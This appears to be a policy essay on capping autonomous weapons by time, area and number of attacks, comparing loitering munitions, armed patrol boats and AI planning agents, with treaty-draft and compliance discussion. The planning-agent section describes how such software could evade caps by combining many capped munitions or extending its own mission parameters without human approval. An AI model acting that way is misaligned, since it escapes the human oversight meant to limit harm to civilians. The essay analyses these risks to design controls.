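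The commander who orders the launch would normally set the time and area, within any limits imposed by the army or a treaty. Testers could check on a firing range that the munition turns back at the boundary and disarms itself on time. A fuel limit is simpler to check, because an inspector can verify without reading any code that a munition with enough fuel for one hour cannot search for five hours.

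Boundaries are harder to enforce because the munition has to calculate its own position. A square of 50 square kilometres is about 7.1 kilometres wide. If jamming causes a navigation error of up to one kilometre in any direction, the munition could attack anywhere in a square 9.1 kilometres wide, which covers about 82 square kilometres. The user would have to draw the boundary a kilometre inside the edge of the area they had checked.

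The rule must also cover what happens when the time runs out. A limit on search time alone would allow a munition to dive into the nearest field, where its warhead may kill someone or remain in the ground, much as a scattered mine can. A better rule would require the user to choose, before launch, where the munition will come down.

### A cap on an armed patrol boat

For a boat, the time limit should apply to the permission to attack, not to the patrol. A boat could stay at sea for 30 days, but its permission to attack would lapse every six hours unless an officer renewed it. That would require 120 decisions, each based on recent information about who is in the area. The officer could also redraw the permitted area each time so that it moved with the boat.

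A cap on attacks matters more for a boat than for a munition because the boat carries several missiles. In the earlier example of an aircraft with ample missiles hunting tanks, having to stop after the first attack would cut the chance of a wrong attack from 63 to 11 per cent. The gain lasts only if somebody checks what the first missile hit before allowing a second, rather than renewing permission automatically.

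The same cap limits the harm from faults that repeat. If the software mistakes every trawler of one design for a warship, a boat with eight missiles could attack eight trawlers. With a cap of one attack, it could attack only one before an officer had to look. The cap would not save the first crew, but it limits what Scharre calls damage potential, even when nobody has foreseen the fault.

A navy could check compliance by comparing the boat's record of permissions with its track, its sensor recordings and the number of missiles left. Outsiders would find this much harder, because a missile launch looks the same whether or not permission had lapsed. The December draft relied on each state's own mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations, and did not provide for outside inspection. Caps enforced by software are also easy to change. A navy could extend a six-hour limit to six days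 in a few minutes, whereas changing a mine's battery life requires modifying the mine itself.

### A cap on a planning agent

The same limits are much less useful for software that plans and directs an operation. A one-minute cap on running time would still allow about 100 solutions at the speed of the tools in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment. Time limits suit a munition because the longer it operates, the older its user's information gets and the more things can enter its path, but planning software can make a serious mistake in its first second, even with up-to-date information.

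An area limit would usefully keep the planner from attacking outside a region, but it would not restrict the reasons for an attack or its consequences elsewhere. A planner confined to one province could still order forces to destroy a bridge that supplies a city downstream, or move air defences away from a port, and the enemy could respond anywhere.

Counting attacks has a similar weakness, because ten strikes on empty trenches count for ten times as much as one strike on an enemy's nuclear command post. The count is a useful guide to possible harm for a munition that seeks radars, since its attacks are all of roughly the same kind, but it is much less useful for a planner that can choose any target and any weapon.

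The planner could also combine weapons that each stay within a strict cap. If it launched 200 loitering munitions, each limited to one hour, one attack and a different 50 square kilometres, they would together search 10,000 square kilometres and could make 200 attacks. Preventing this would require a cap on the whole operation that the planner could not raise.

The clause about mission parameters therefore matters more here than any numerical limit, because software that can extend a munition's time or enlarge its area controls the limit. The December draft would have required human intervention for significant changes, and in September Docherty urged governments to keep such a safeguard. Israel preferred to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, because it thought lawful updates within preset limits should not require human intervention in real time. That is reasonable for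 a drone that changes course around a storm, but it would leave planning software to determine whether its own changes are lawful.

| | Loitering munition | Patrol boat | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a time cap bounds | How old the user's information can be at an attack | The same, between renewals | Running time, but hardly the number of choices |
| What an area cap bounds | Which false targets it can meet | The same, in an area that can move | Where its units attack, but not the wider effects |
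| What a cap on attacks bounds | Wrong attacks, if it covers the whole launch | Wrong attacks before an officer looks | The number of attacks, but not their importance |
| Who would set the caps | The commander who orders the launch | The officer who renews permission | The commander of the whole operation |
| How to check compliance | Range trials, fuel capacity and flight records | Permissions compared with track and missiles used | Records of every order and of who approved it |

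A planner needs limits on its task. A commander could let it assign fuel trucks but not choose targets, or let it choose among targets that people have approved but not add new ones. A separate program could block orders that lack an officer's approval. Records of every order would show whether the planner stayed within its limits, but not whether its plans were wise.

Existing rules do little to control planners. A planner that only makes proposals is a decision-support system, which the ICRC's paper does not address. If it sends orders directly to armed drones, the planner and drones together may meet the December draft's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers weapons and other components that work as one system. The caps would then apply to the combination, but they would limit where and how long the drones attack much more effectively than what the planner decides.

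### Long patrols in empty sea

A fixed cap would forbid some safe uses. If a treaty limited every autonomous weapon to one hour and 50 square kilometres, a navy could not use an autonomous boat to guard a large stretch of ocean where no civilian ship has passed for days. The same limits might be far too loose near a busy port. Canada made the general point in Geneva that the right measures depend on context.

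It is fair to object to a universal limit, but the Red Cross delegate noted that the measures proposed in Geneva set no maximum area or time. A commander can therefore choose a period of a month and an area covering a whole sea, and still claim to have set a limit. A rule needs some way to distinguish long permissions that are justified from those that are careless.

A time limit can be based on how long a civilian vessel would take to arrive. Suppose aircraft survey a patrol area and find two enemy warships, with no other vessel in the area or within 100 nautical miles of its edge. A merchant ship travelling at 20 knots would need five hours to enter. Until then, the autonomous boat could hunt the warships without meeting a newly arrived merchant ship, however large the area is. The officer could order another survey and renew the permission. In a strait with merchant ships one nautical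 mile from the edge, the limit would be three minutes.

The calculation depends on an accurate survey, but aircraft may miss a wooden fishing boat and the survey takes time. A careful officer would therefore subtract a margin from the five hours. A faster civilian vessel would shorten the permitted time further.

The 1996 mines protocol combines fixed limits with an exception of this kind, for minefields that soldiers fence and watch. A rule for autonomous weapons could likewise set a short default time limit and allow more time where the user has confirmed that no civilians are present and keeps checking. This exception would cover the boat in the empty ocean but not a munition over a town.

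An officer under pressure could abuse the exception by declaring a sea empty after a glance at an old satellite image. A navy could make this harder by storing the survey with each permission, so that investigators could later compare what the officer knew with what the boat attacked.
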